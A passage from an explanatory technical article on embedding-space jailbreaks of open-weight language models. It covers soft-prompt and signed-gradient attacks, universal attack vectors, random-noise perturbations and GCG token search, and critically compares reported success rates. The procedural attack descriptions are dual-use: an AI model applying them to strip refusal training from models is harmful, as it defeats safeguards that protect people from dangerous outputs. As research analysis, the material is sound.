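# Continuous embedding-space attacks on language models

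## Tokens, embeddings and refusals

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the preceding text. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers that the network takes as input. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker chooses these input vectors directly and can use vectors that don't match any token. The goal is usually to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers also use this method to test whether a model has lost knowledge that someone tried to remove from it.

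The attacker needs to run a copy of the model and inspect its internals, so the attack mostly applies to open-weight models. These are models whose parameters, or "weights" (the numbers set during training), anyone can download.

### From a sentence to the next token

Llama 2 7B is a convenient example because it is small and often used in research on these attacks. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a standard transformer, the usual network design for language models, with about 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small pieces and merges the pairs that occur together most often, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several. It splits numbers into single digits and uses raw bytes for characters it has no token for.

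Hugging Face's *Llama 2*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, gives an example in which the tokenizer turns "Hello this is a test" into six numbers: 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263, 1243. The 1 marks the beginning of the input, and the other five stand for the five words. These numbers are only row labels, so 338 and 263 being close together doesn't mean that "is" and "a" have similar meanings.

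The next step uses the model's embedding table, which has one row per token. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists the table's size as 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131 million numbers. Software looks up rows 1, 15043, 445 and so on, and stacks them into a grid of 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 real numbers that represents the sentence. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on this grid and doesn't use the token labels.

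The grid passes through 32 layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier positions into later ones and then transforms every position separately. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_{32000}$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

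After "Hello this is a test", a full stop would presumably get a high probability and "giraffe" a tiny one. Software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

Newer models have bigger vocabularies. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,019 for GPT-4o.

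### Vectors that no text produces

The 32 layers do arithmetic on any grid with 4,096 columns, whether or not it came from text. For example, the number-by-number average of the table's rows for "cat" and "dog" is almost certainly not itself a row of the table, so no text produces it. The transformer will still compute next-token probabilities from it.

A user can supply such a vector without modifying the model. The Hugging Face library has a standard option, `inputs_embeds`, for passing vectors in place of token numbers. Its documentation recommends this option to users who want more control over how tokens become vectors.

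The text interface normally restricts inputs to the rows of the embedding table. A chat window takes typed text, and an API (the channel through which other programs send requests to a company's model) usually does too. The company's software then tokenizes the text and looks up the rows, so a user can choose only which rows go in and in what order. An attack under this restriction is a token-level attack, and it produces something a person can type. Models that also take images complicate this, because an image enters as numbers that can vary almost smoothly.

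### Refusals and jailbreaks

After its first and longest training phase, Llama 2 simply continues text. Meta also released a chat version, and Touvron and colleagues describe how they taught it to decline requests. Annotators first wrote requests that might draw out unsafe answers, along with the answers they thought the model should give. In one mild example, the request asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the answer politely declines and offers constructive feedback. The team then trained the model to imitate these answers.

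After only a few thousand such demonstrations, the team switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a risky prompt, compared several of the model's responses and chose the safest. The team trained a separate reward model to predict those choices, then trained the chat model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. Finally, they put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky request, collected the more careful answer that resulted, and trained the model to give that answer without the line.

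Refusal training changes a model's weights so that, after certain inputs, the tokens of "I cannot" become very probable and the tokens of a helpful answer become improbable. It doesn't add a separate mechanism for blocking requests. Because the training examples are all text, the model learns to refuse on inputs made of rows of the embedding table. It isn't trained on vectors between those rows, such as the average of the embeddings for "cat" and "dog".

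The same paper offers some evidence that the learned behaviour relies on surface features. Touvron and colleagues built a test set of 210 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. The chat model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much higher share of the requests in this set. They say the model sometimes has trouble when a harmless prompt contains a word like "bomb" that often appears in unsafe text.

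A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its refusal training should have made it decline. Over 350 people took part in Meta's attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release, and they found that early versions often complied if the request came as a song, a story or a poem. People found these jailbreaks by trial and error. An embedding-space attack instead uses an optimisation procedure, which can use inputs that no person could have typed.

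Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge rates the attack successful. For Llama 2-Chat, people rated the answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Touvron and colleagues warn that the result depends on the choice of prompts and on the raters' own views. Papers on attacks mostly automate the judging, often with a judge model, a second model that reads the answer (and often the request) and returns a verdict or a score.

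Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used two tests of attack success that take little compute. The first searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't assist" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. They point out that this test can mistake a harmful answer containing "Sorry" for a refusal, and gibberish for a success. They therefore also scored each answer with a small toxicity classifier.

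They also chose a generous measure, cumulative success, which counts a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. They argue that a model shouldn't give a harmful answer even once, however often someone asks. Suppose an attacker tries 100 requests five times each, and each round succeeds on 40 of them, but not the same 40 every time. The cumulative figure could then be as high as 100%, while the figure for any one round stays at 40%. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

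### Where the attack came from

The idea is older than chat models and started with pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it output a label of their choosing. In symbols, with $x$ the image, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the wrong label, they searched for the change $r$ that solves

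$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where the last condition just keeps every one of the $m$ pixel values in the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they settled for an approximation, and the approximation was good enough. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich", and the alterations were barely visible. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

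Random noise harms a model much less than an adversarial change does, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. In an experiment on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier's accuracy was still 51%.

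An attacker uses the gradient to find a good direction. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. Moving each input number slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the loss. Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, but it needs the model's weights. Having the weights is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs, so they have to guess directions or get them from another model.

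Images altered to fool one classifier sometimes fool others. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered this way on other classifiers, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

Text resisted the method at first, because a word has no slightly different neighbour to move to. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, got around this by changing the embeddings. For each training text they computed the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of the correct label and added

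$$r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

to the text's embeddings, which pushes them a distance $\epsilon$ in roughly the worst direction. This is a bounded perturbation: $\epsilon$ caps its size. They then trained the classifier to get the label right anyway. (They also had to rescale the embeddings, since otherwise the network could have learned huge vectors next to which a push of $\epsilon$ is nothing.)

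The adversarial training was meant to improve classification. On film reviews, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and a variant that also uses unlabelled text cut it to 5.91%. Random noise on the same labelled reviews only lowered it to 7.20%. The embeddings also improved. "Bad" had been among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences, but it dropped to 19th after adversarial training.

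Miyato and colleagues said they did not intend this as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an adversary presumably can't access the embedding layer. The assumption about access was reasonable for a classifier on its owner's servers, but it no longer holds once the weights are public.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) showed in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that free vectors are useful for steering large models. They froze all 11 billion weights of a model, placed a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input, and trained only those vectors, using gradients to raise the probability of the correct answers on an ordinary task such as answering questions about a passage. The trained vectors form a soft prompt, which sits in the input like extra tokens. A soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers per task. On SuperGLUE, a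 set of eight English comprehension tasks, soft prompts (100 vectors long in the main experiments) matched the quality of retraining the entire model, at least at the largest size. The largest model did well even with a single vector.

The learned vectors are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues found that the real tokens nearest to each vector formed tidy clusters, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", but the words made little sense when read in order. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient ways of adapting models, attributes the method's appeal to turning a search over discrete text into a continuous problem that gradient descent can handle. These uses are not attacks, but the procedure works for any target output, including the opening words of an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

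In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (October 2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues proposed that use as a threat to open models. They gave two reasons why researchers had mostly ignored it. Most work on attacks targeted closed commercial models, whose APIs usually require text. An attacker also can't build the vectors on an open model and transfer them to a closed one, since each model has its own embedding space. They argued, however, that people can do plenty of harm without a commercial model. Someone who wants to spread misinformation or run troll accounts on social media can download an open model and use that.

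The attack starts from the embeddings of a real request and adjusts all the vectors at once along the gradient. It sets no limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change, so the optimisation can move the vectors arbitrarily far from any word. The input doesn't have to look normal to a person, as a doctored photograph does. The researchers reported that the attack worked with very little computation. Since a decade of work on images had not produced networks that reliably withstand attacks on continuous inputs, they asked whether open models can be safeguarded against this attack at all.

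## How an embedding-space attack is computed

The usual version of the attack comes from *Soft Prompt Threats*. Schwinn and colleagues leave the request unchanged, append a few free vectors to it, and adjust only those vectors until the model is likely to start its answer with words of agreement.

### The objective and the update

Suppose a model refuses to write limericks, and an attacker wants it to answer "Write a limerick about my neighbour's hedge". The attack then goes as follows:

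1. The attacker's software tokenizes the request and looks up the embeddings. This gives a grid $e$ with one row per token.
2. It adds a grid $v$ of extra rows, which are the free vectors. Schwinn and colleagues started them off as the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks.
3. The attacker writes a target $y$, which is the opening of a compliant answer. Here it could be "Sure, here is a limerick about your neighbour's hedge".
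4. The software runs the model on $e$ followed by $v$ and computes how probable $y$ is as the next piece of text.
5. It computes the gradient with respect to $v$, moves $v$ a small step in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and goes back to step 4.

The weights stay frozen throughout.

The attack lowers the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. For a target of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ it is

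$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, v),\, y\big) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_j \mid e, v, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $F$ is the model, $\|$ means that the rows of $v$ follow the rows of $e$, and $p$ is the softmax probability of a token given everything before it. (Software often divides the sum by $m$, which doesn't change where the minimum lies.) Each target token gets its probability on the assumption that the earlier target tokens are already in place, so one run of the model is enough to score the whole target.

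Suppose the target begins with the tokens "Sure", ",", "here" and "is", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss over these four tokens is about 6.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 7.3. Nearly all of it comes from "Sure", because refusal training has made "I cannot" the likely start. If the attack raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.5, and the chance of the model generating all four tokens in order rises from 0.06% to 58%.

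The update rule is

$$v^{t+1} = v^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_{v}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, v^{t}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where $t$ counts the steps, $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the free vectors, $\operatorname{sign}$ replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, and $\alpha$ is the step size. On Llama 2 7B, 20 free vectors hold 81,920 numbers. Each step moves every one of them up or down by $\alpha$, all at the same time.

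Taking the sign discards the gradient's size and keeps only its direction along each coordinate. In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues found that the attack also works without the sign but takes about ten times as many steps. In 2024 they tried plain gradient descent, gradients rescaled to a fixed length, and momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), and found that the signed version was the most stable. The 2023 formula has a plus sign in front of $\alpha$. This is evidently a misprint, because a plus sign would raise the loss and the accompanying text describes descent. The 2024 papers have a minus sign.

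### Why an opening is enough, and when it isn't

The loss covers only the target, which is the opening line of the answer, so the model has to produce the limerick about hedges itself once the optimisation is over. Schwinn and colleagues rely on the model being likely to stay in the same "mode" and produce related text after it starts an affirmative answer. They credit this observation to Zou and colleagues, who used a token-level attack earlier in 2023 to show that an affirmative opening was enough to get whole paragraphs and pieces of code.

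A model that begins by agreeing to a request tends to go on to fulfil it, because it generates one token at a time and its own opening becomes part of the text it continues. In ordinary text, "Sure, here is a limerick:" is almost always followed by a limerick. Refusals usually come in the first few words, so refusal training presumably does little to teach a model to stop after it has agreed.

Some direct evidence links the probability of the opening to the content that follows. For one attack on Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues sorted the answers by loss and scored their toxicity with a small classifier. Low-loss attacks produced many more toxic answers than high-loss ones, even though the loss covered only the opening.

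However, the model can produce the opening and then refuse or fail to provide what was requested. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that start with agreement and then turn into a disclaimer, and others that accept the topic but never deliver the content. In the limerick example, an answer of the second kind would have a title and the headings "Verse" and "Notes", but no verse.

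In other cases the output becomes repetitive. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues saw answers that moved away from the target and repeated one phrase. The final version of their 2024 paper adds that free vectors initialised from one repeated character often led the model to repeat that character in its output. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) reports that very long optimisation tends to end in repetition, and attributes this to overfitting. Optimisation can keep making the target more probable long after it is probable enough, and the objective does not reward preserving whatever in the input would support sensible text afterwards. In one configuration, clipping the input values raised the success rate from 62% to 83%.

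In 2023 Schwinn and colleagues expected to fix the repetition by adding a loss term on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. This might not work, because repeated text becomes very predictable after the first few rounds and so often has low perplexity.

### Variants

The 2023 version of the attack added a perturbation $r$ to the prompt's own embeddings $e$, so the model received $e + r$. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues switched to placing separate vectors $v$ alongside the prompt's embeddings, which stay unchanged. They feared that altering the request would overfit the target and degrade the text.

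Li and colleagues went back to altering the request and argue that the fear of off-topic answers was exaggerated, since most answers in their analysis stayed on topic. The clipped-inputs paper moves furthest from this approach by optimising the entire input from scratch, using only a desired output and no request. The less an attack relies on a request, the more its target output has to indicate the subject of the question.

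Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far $v$ may move, because they wanted to know the worst output an attack can get from a model. Miyato and colleagues' training method instead bounds the perturbation, capping the distance at some $\epsilon$.

Li and colleagues use a softer restraint. They add a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance between the altered vectors and the original ones:

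$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(e + r),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \|r\|_2^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on distance from the original vectors. In the paper's experiments, every altered vector stayed closer to its original token than to any other, so rounding each vector to the nearest token returned the exact original request. The paper calls the attack invisible at the level of the text. Rounding also removes the attack's entire effect, so typing the resulting text into the model only submits the original request.

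**One request or many.** An individual attack optimises a fresh set of vectors for each request. A universal attack uses one set for all of them and minimises the average loss over $N$ requests $e_1, \dots, e_N$, each with its own target $y_i$:

$$\min_{v} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_i \,\|\, v),\, y_i\big)$$

If universal attack vectors also work on new requests, the attacker can reuse them without writing another target or repeating the optimisation. In the final version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors on half of the standard requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, and tried them on the other half. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests with Llama 2 7B chat.

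### What Schwinn and colleagues measured

In the 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues ran the attack against Llama 2 7B chat on harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published, each paired with an affirmative opening. They report a "trigger response rate" of 100% after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. The name suggests that they counted how often the model produced the target opening. The attack got the model to agree quickly, but this is little evidence of the quality of the answers.

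The first version of the 2024 paper has a fuller experiment on the same 520 requests, now known as AdvBench. Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, all with about 7 billion parameters, using 1, 5 or 20 free vectors. They ran each attack for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they had the model generate 100 tokens and searched them for stock refusal phrases, which gave them 20 chances per request.

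Individual attacks received two scores, one for cumulative success over the 20 checks and a stricter one that uses only the first point at which the attack triggers the target response. With 20 vectors, cumulative success was 100% on Llama 2 and LlamaGuard, 99.4% on Mistral and 97.9% on Vicuna. The lowest figure was 89.4%, for Llama 2 with a single vector.

On the stricter score, the result for Llama 2 fell to 68.5% with 20 vectors and to 53.8% with one. The results for the other three models barely changed and stayed above 93%.

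For nearly a third of the requests, Llama 2 gave the agreeable opening and then text that the keyword search still classed as a refusal. Slightly different vectors from another step of the same optimisation produced an answer that passed. Later vectors were not reliably better, so more optimisation doesn't fully explain this. In tests of universal attacks on unseen requests, the final vectors did worse than earlier ones. With 20 vectors optimised on a quarter of the requests, the final set worked on 66.9% of the remaining requests for Llama 2, while the cumulative figure was 99.0%. A large part of the near-perfect scores therefore comes from trying many slightly different inputs and keeping the best.

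The cumulative figure is the right one for an attacker who wants a single answer, since they can read 20 and pick the good one. Someone who wants to produce thousands of texts without reading them would need a way to find the good ones automatically.

Cumulative scoring also magnifies the errors of the scorer. Suppose a harmless answer has a 5% chance of slipping past the keyword list at each check. If the checks were independent, the share of requests wrongly counted as broken after 20 checks would be

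$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Checks along one optimisation run are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the direction is clear.

### What keyword scoring misses

The scorer's errors can be large. Li and colleagues ran their own version of the added-vector attack on AdvBench and scored the answers both by keywords and with two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both had to call an answer harmful. On Llama 3.2 3B, the keyword score was 82.7% and the judged score 18.1%, so most of the keyword "successes" were texts without a refusal phrase that at least one judge rated as safe. A search for English refusal phrases counts looping text, empty headings and refusals in another language as successes.

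Keyword matching can also undercount successful attacks. Li and colleagues' own attack on Qwen3 4B scored 38.7% by keywords and 72.7% with the judges. A harmful answer that mentions legality or safety in passing can match a phrase on the keyword list and count as a refusal.

Something similar may explain why the same few requests resisted nearly every attack on Mistral in Schwinn and colleagues' 2024 results. Eleven of the twelve requests they list contain the word "illegal". An answer to such a request would probably repeat the word, so these may be scoring errors rather than refusals.

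For the final version of the paper, Schwinn and colleagues replaced the keyword search with the HarmBench judge model and the AdvBench requests with HarmBench's. Individual attacks reached 100% cumulative success over 20 checks on every model they were tried on, including Llama 3 70B and two models with the circuit-breaking defence. So the main result doesn't depend on the keyword list. But the paper reports only cumulative success for individual attacks, so it has no figure based on the judge model to compare with the 68.5%.

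According to the appendix, the 100 tokens that the team scored come after the request, the free vectors and the target. This suggests that the target was already in place when the model began to write, so the score would reflect how well the model continues from an agreeable opening. A user of the attack would normally need the model to produce that opening as well.

Li and colleagues let the model write the whole answer. With their two judges, the added-vector attack succeeded on 49.2% of AdvBench requests for Llama 2, 46.2% for Vicuna, and about 18% for both Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. These rates are far below 100%, but the two studies differ in the number of tries, the scorer, the requests and who wrote the opening, all of which could affect the rates.

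Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which scored between 72% and 79% in the same test. It got up to four attempts per request, each with a different target, and moved on to the next only when the keyword search found a refusal. After the first attempt alone, its keyword score on AdvBench was lower than that of added vectors on three of the four models (21.7% against 40.6% on Llama 2, for example) and about the same on Qwen3. Li and colleagues don't report the judged scores for the first attempt, so it is hard to tell how much of the final lead comes from altering the request and how much from the retries.

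Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether the vectors make the model's writing worse. The attacked answers had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones on all the models they compared, which they take as a sign that the attack preserves quality. This is weak evidence on its own, since repetitive text would also lower perplexity. Toxicity rose significantly on Llama 2 and Mistral but not on Vicuna. They did not check whether the answers were correct, so false instructions written fluently and confidently would count as a success.

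### Random noise instead of gradients

All of these attacks choose the direction of each step with a gradient. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, drop the gradient altogether. They add an independent random number to every entry of the prompt's embeddings and let the model answer:

$$e' = e + Z, \qquad Z_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

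Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack adds noise only to the prompt, not to the tokens the model generates. If the answer is a refusal or nonsense, the attacker draws new noise and tries again. The attack uses no target or loss, and the only optimisation is choosing $\sigma$ for each model by trying several values on a small sample of harmful requests.

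They tested six models on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, another standard collection. Claude Opus 4.6 classed each answer as safe, unsafe or degenerate (off topic, nonsensical or harmlessly stuck), and the researchers read every answer it marked unsafe. An attack counted as successful on a request if at least one draw produced an unsafe answer. By this measure, noise succeeded on all 100 requests for all six models, compared with a mean of 81% for optimised soft prompts.

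| Model | No attack | Soft prompt | Noise, 20 draws | Most draws any request needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 100% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 93% | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% | 14 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 100% | 8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 100% | 12 |

The effect of noise on Llama 3.1 looks real. Without noise, the model gave an unsafe answer to only 8 of the 100 requests, even with 20 sampled answers per request, so ordinary randomness in the output can't explain the rise to 100 with noise. On average, it took 1.8 draws of noise per request to get an unsafe answer.

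It is surprising that random noise can stop a language model from refusing a request, given that it did so little to the image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested. One difference is that, to avoid a refusal, the noise only has to move the model away from the few openings that lead to "no" while leaving the topic intact, rather than produce a particular answer. The amount of noise also differs. Dubey and colleagues estimate that it ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the embeddings, depending on the model, and they are puzzled that the meaning of the request survives at the upper end.

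The claim that noise beats optimisation is less convincing. Noise could be redrawn without limit, although this affected the result for only one model, Qwen2.5. There, noise had failed on seven requests after 20 draws, and Dubey and colleagues kept drawing, up to 160 times, until it worked on all of them. If every model were capped at 20 draws, the mean success rate for noise would be 98.8%, but on Qwen2.5 noise would fall slightly behind soft prompts, at 93% against 95%.

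A bigger problem is that the 20 runs may not be comparable across methods. Each noise run uses a new input, but Dubey and colleagues describe the soft-prompt change to the input as deterministic, so its 20 runs seem to be 20 outputs sampled with the same vectors. They report that extra runs didn't help the other methods, as one would expect if the vectors never change. Schwinn and colleagues had raised their figure on Llama 2 from 68.5% to 100% by checking different vectors along the optimisation. A fair comparison would also vary the soft-prompt vectors between runs, for example by using 20 different stopping points or starting values.

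Mistral and SmolLM3 gave unsafe answers to at least 97% of the requests when asked directly, so a perfect score on them is almost no evidence that an attack works. Excluding them doesn't close the gap (soft prompts then average 79%), but the soft prompts may not have been working well, since they succeeded on 70% of requests to Mistral while asking directly succeeded on 99%. The vectors presumably damaged Mistral's output, and better-chosen ones might have done better on the other models too.

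The results also depend on what counts as harmful. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which noise succeeded on a model and every other method failed. These cases involve only four different requests: a medical treatment plan for someone with AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia, a bot that recommends investments, and an explicit story. The first three are requests for expert advice that a cautious model might decline or answer in general terms with a suggestion to see a professional. A rater could reasonably class such an answer as safe or unsafe, so these cases are little evidence of whether noise gets past firmer refusals. Dubey and colleagues also count a loop of harmful text as unsafe, which makes success easier for a method that often produces loops.

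The paper names two much more serious requests that it says no other method broke on any model. But it also reports that soft prompts broke all 100 requests on SmolLM3, so at least one of the two statements must be wrong.

The speed advantage is also uncertain. Dubey and colleagues report a first success within about a minute on every model and say that the other methods took longer. Schwinn and colleagues had measured an average of between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds for their optimised attack. The two teams used different models and may not have timed the same work, so we can't tell from these figures which method is faster. But the figures don't support the idea that computing gradients makes an attack slow.

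An earlier noise experiment found a weaker effect. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise at every layer of the network, drawing new noise for each forward pass, and measured the share of all outputs that a safety classifier rated as unsafe. Noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%, and the increase was statistically significant for most of the models they tested. Because they didn't pick the best of many draws, their figure is closer to what a single attempt achieves.

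Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. As Shahani and Scheutz increased the noise, it went directly from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text at all, and they found no level in between at which it complied. The smaller Qwen2.5 model also resisted Dubey and colleagues' attack the longest. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that the developers' use of reinforcement learning in safety training explains the difference, but they did not test this by training otherwise identical models with and without it.

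## Why vectors are easier to search than tokens

Embedding-space attacks and text-only attacks can both search for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The text-only search is much slower and more likely to fail because every position in the suffix must hold a real token.

### How a search over tokens works

The best-known token-level attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It appends 20 tokens to the request and changes one of them at each step:

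1. The software runs the model on the request, the suffix and the target opening, and computes the gradient of the loss at each suffix position.
2. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and shortlists the best 256.
3. It draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

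For a swap from token $a$ to token $b$ at position $i$, with embeddings $E_a$ and $E_b$, the estimate in step 2 amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \nabla_{v_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot (E_b - E_a)$$

This formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from one token to the other. That is roughly true for a tiny move, but swapping tokens is a large move, and the rate can change a lot along the way. The estimate is therefore only reliable enough to shortlist candidates, and GCG has to run the model on each one to find the best. Over the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used, that takes 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix. An embedding-space attack needs only one forward and one backward pass per step.

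Small details matter a lot in this kind of search. AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and only tries swaps there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B chat output exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of them and AutoPrompt on 3%, with the same number of candidates per step.

Schwinn and colleagues timed four text-producing attacks, including GCG, on five models. The average time per attack ranged from about 3.5 to 37 minutes, depending on the method and the model, while the group's own embedding-space attack took little more than a second.

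### The size of the two spaces

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and specifying one takes about 300 bits. Twenty free vectors contain 81,920 numbers, which take about 1.3 million bits at 16 bits each, over 4,000 times as many.

The vector space is larger than the token space, but it is easier to search because the attacker can follow the gradient. At any point, the gradient gives a direction for each of the 81,920 numbers, and it is accurate for small steps. A token suffix can't be changed in small steps, because even the smallest change replaces a whole token. About 640,000 other suffixes differ from it by one token, and GCG tests 512 of them at a time. Good points may also be common in the vector space, since Dubey and colleagues found some using random noise without a gradient.

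The larger space also contains the smaller one. Every string of $n$ tokens has a sequence of $n$ embeddings, and an embedding-space attack is free to choose exactly that sequence. So, for the same model, request and target,

$$\min_{v \,\in\, \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} \mathcal{L}(v) \;\le\; \min_{s \,\in\, V^n} \mathcal{L}(E(s))$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $E(s)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the string $s$, and $d$ is the length of one embedding. (Strictly, the left side should be an infimum, because the loss may keep falling forever without reaching a lowest value.) The best vectors are at least as good as the best tokens. The inequality only holds at equal length, so 20 well-chosen tokens could still beat a single free vector.

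The comparison between vectors and tokens is also between the best possible results, which an optimiser may not find. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that is much worse than the best one. To guarantee a result at least as good as their best token suffix, an attacker can start the descent from that suffix and keep the best point it reaches.

Token searches seem to miss their minimum by a wide margin. On Llama 2, GCG suffixes optimised for individual requests worked on 56% of them, while one suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Each individual search could have chosen that same suffix, so many of those searches presumably missed a suffix that would have worked.

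### A model with three tokens

A toy model with two-dimensional embeddings shows what happens when an attacker tries to turn vectors back into text. Its three tokens are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The model takes one vector $(x, y)$ as input and complies when the score $3x + 4y - 6$ is positive.

The scores of the three tokens are −3, −2 and −9, so the model refuses all of them. A token-level attacker can try the entire vocabulary without finding a token that works.

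An embedding-space attacker starts from the best token, (0, 1). The gradient of the score is (3, 4). Both entries are positive, so a signed step of 0.5 raises both coordinates, to (0.5, 1.5). The score there is 1.5 + 6 − 6 = 1.5, and the model complies.

To type this input, the attacker has to replace the vector with a token. The distances from (0.5, 1.5) to the three tokens are about 1.58, 0.71 and 2.12. The nearest token is (0, 1), where the attack started, so the model refuses again.

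Rounding picks the token closest to the optimized vector, but closeness has little to do with the score. The attack moved the vector a short distance in the direction that improves the score, and rounding undoes that move.

This gets worse with more dimensions. If all coordinates matter about equally, going from 2 coordinates to 4,096 multiplies the length of a signed step by about 45 and its effect on the score by 2,048. The gaps between tokens also grow about 45-fold, so a step that is tiny compared with those gaps can still have a big effect. This fits the 2026 experiments by Li, Fung and colleagues, where the altered vectors all stayed closest to their original tokens.

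If the optimisation moves the vectors further from their starting tokens, rounding may return different tokens, but these don't work either. The nearest token can still be far from the optimised vector, so rounding can make a large, unoptimised change. Twenty such changes happen at once, and each alters the context for the others.

Experiments are consistent with this. Schwinn and colleagues rounded their optimised vectors to the nearest embeddings, and the resulting attacks were ineffective. Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to attack a model with soft prompts but described the process as "not reversible". *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls the drop in quality the "projection gap".

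No token breaks the toy model, which is an exaggeration. GCG shows that real models often have token suffixes that work, but rounding isn't a good way to find them.

### Keeping the vectors close to tokens

Several methods try to get the speed of gradient-based search while still producing text. Most build the restriction to tokens into the optimisation, so that the attack loses less of its effectiveness when the final vectors are converted to tokens.

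Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replaced each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. If the weights at one position are $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_V$, which are positive and add up to 1, the model receives the vector

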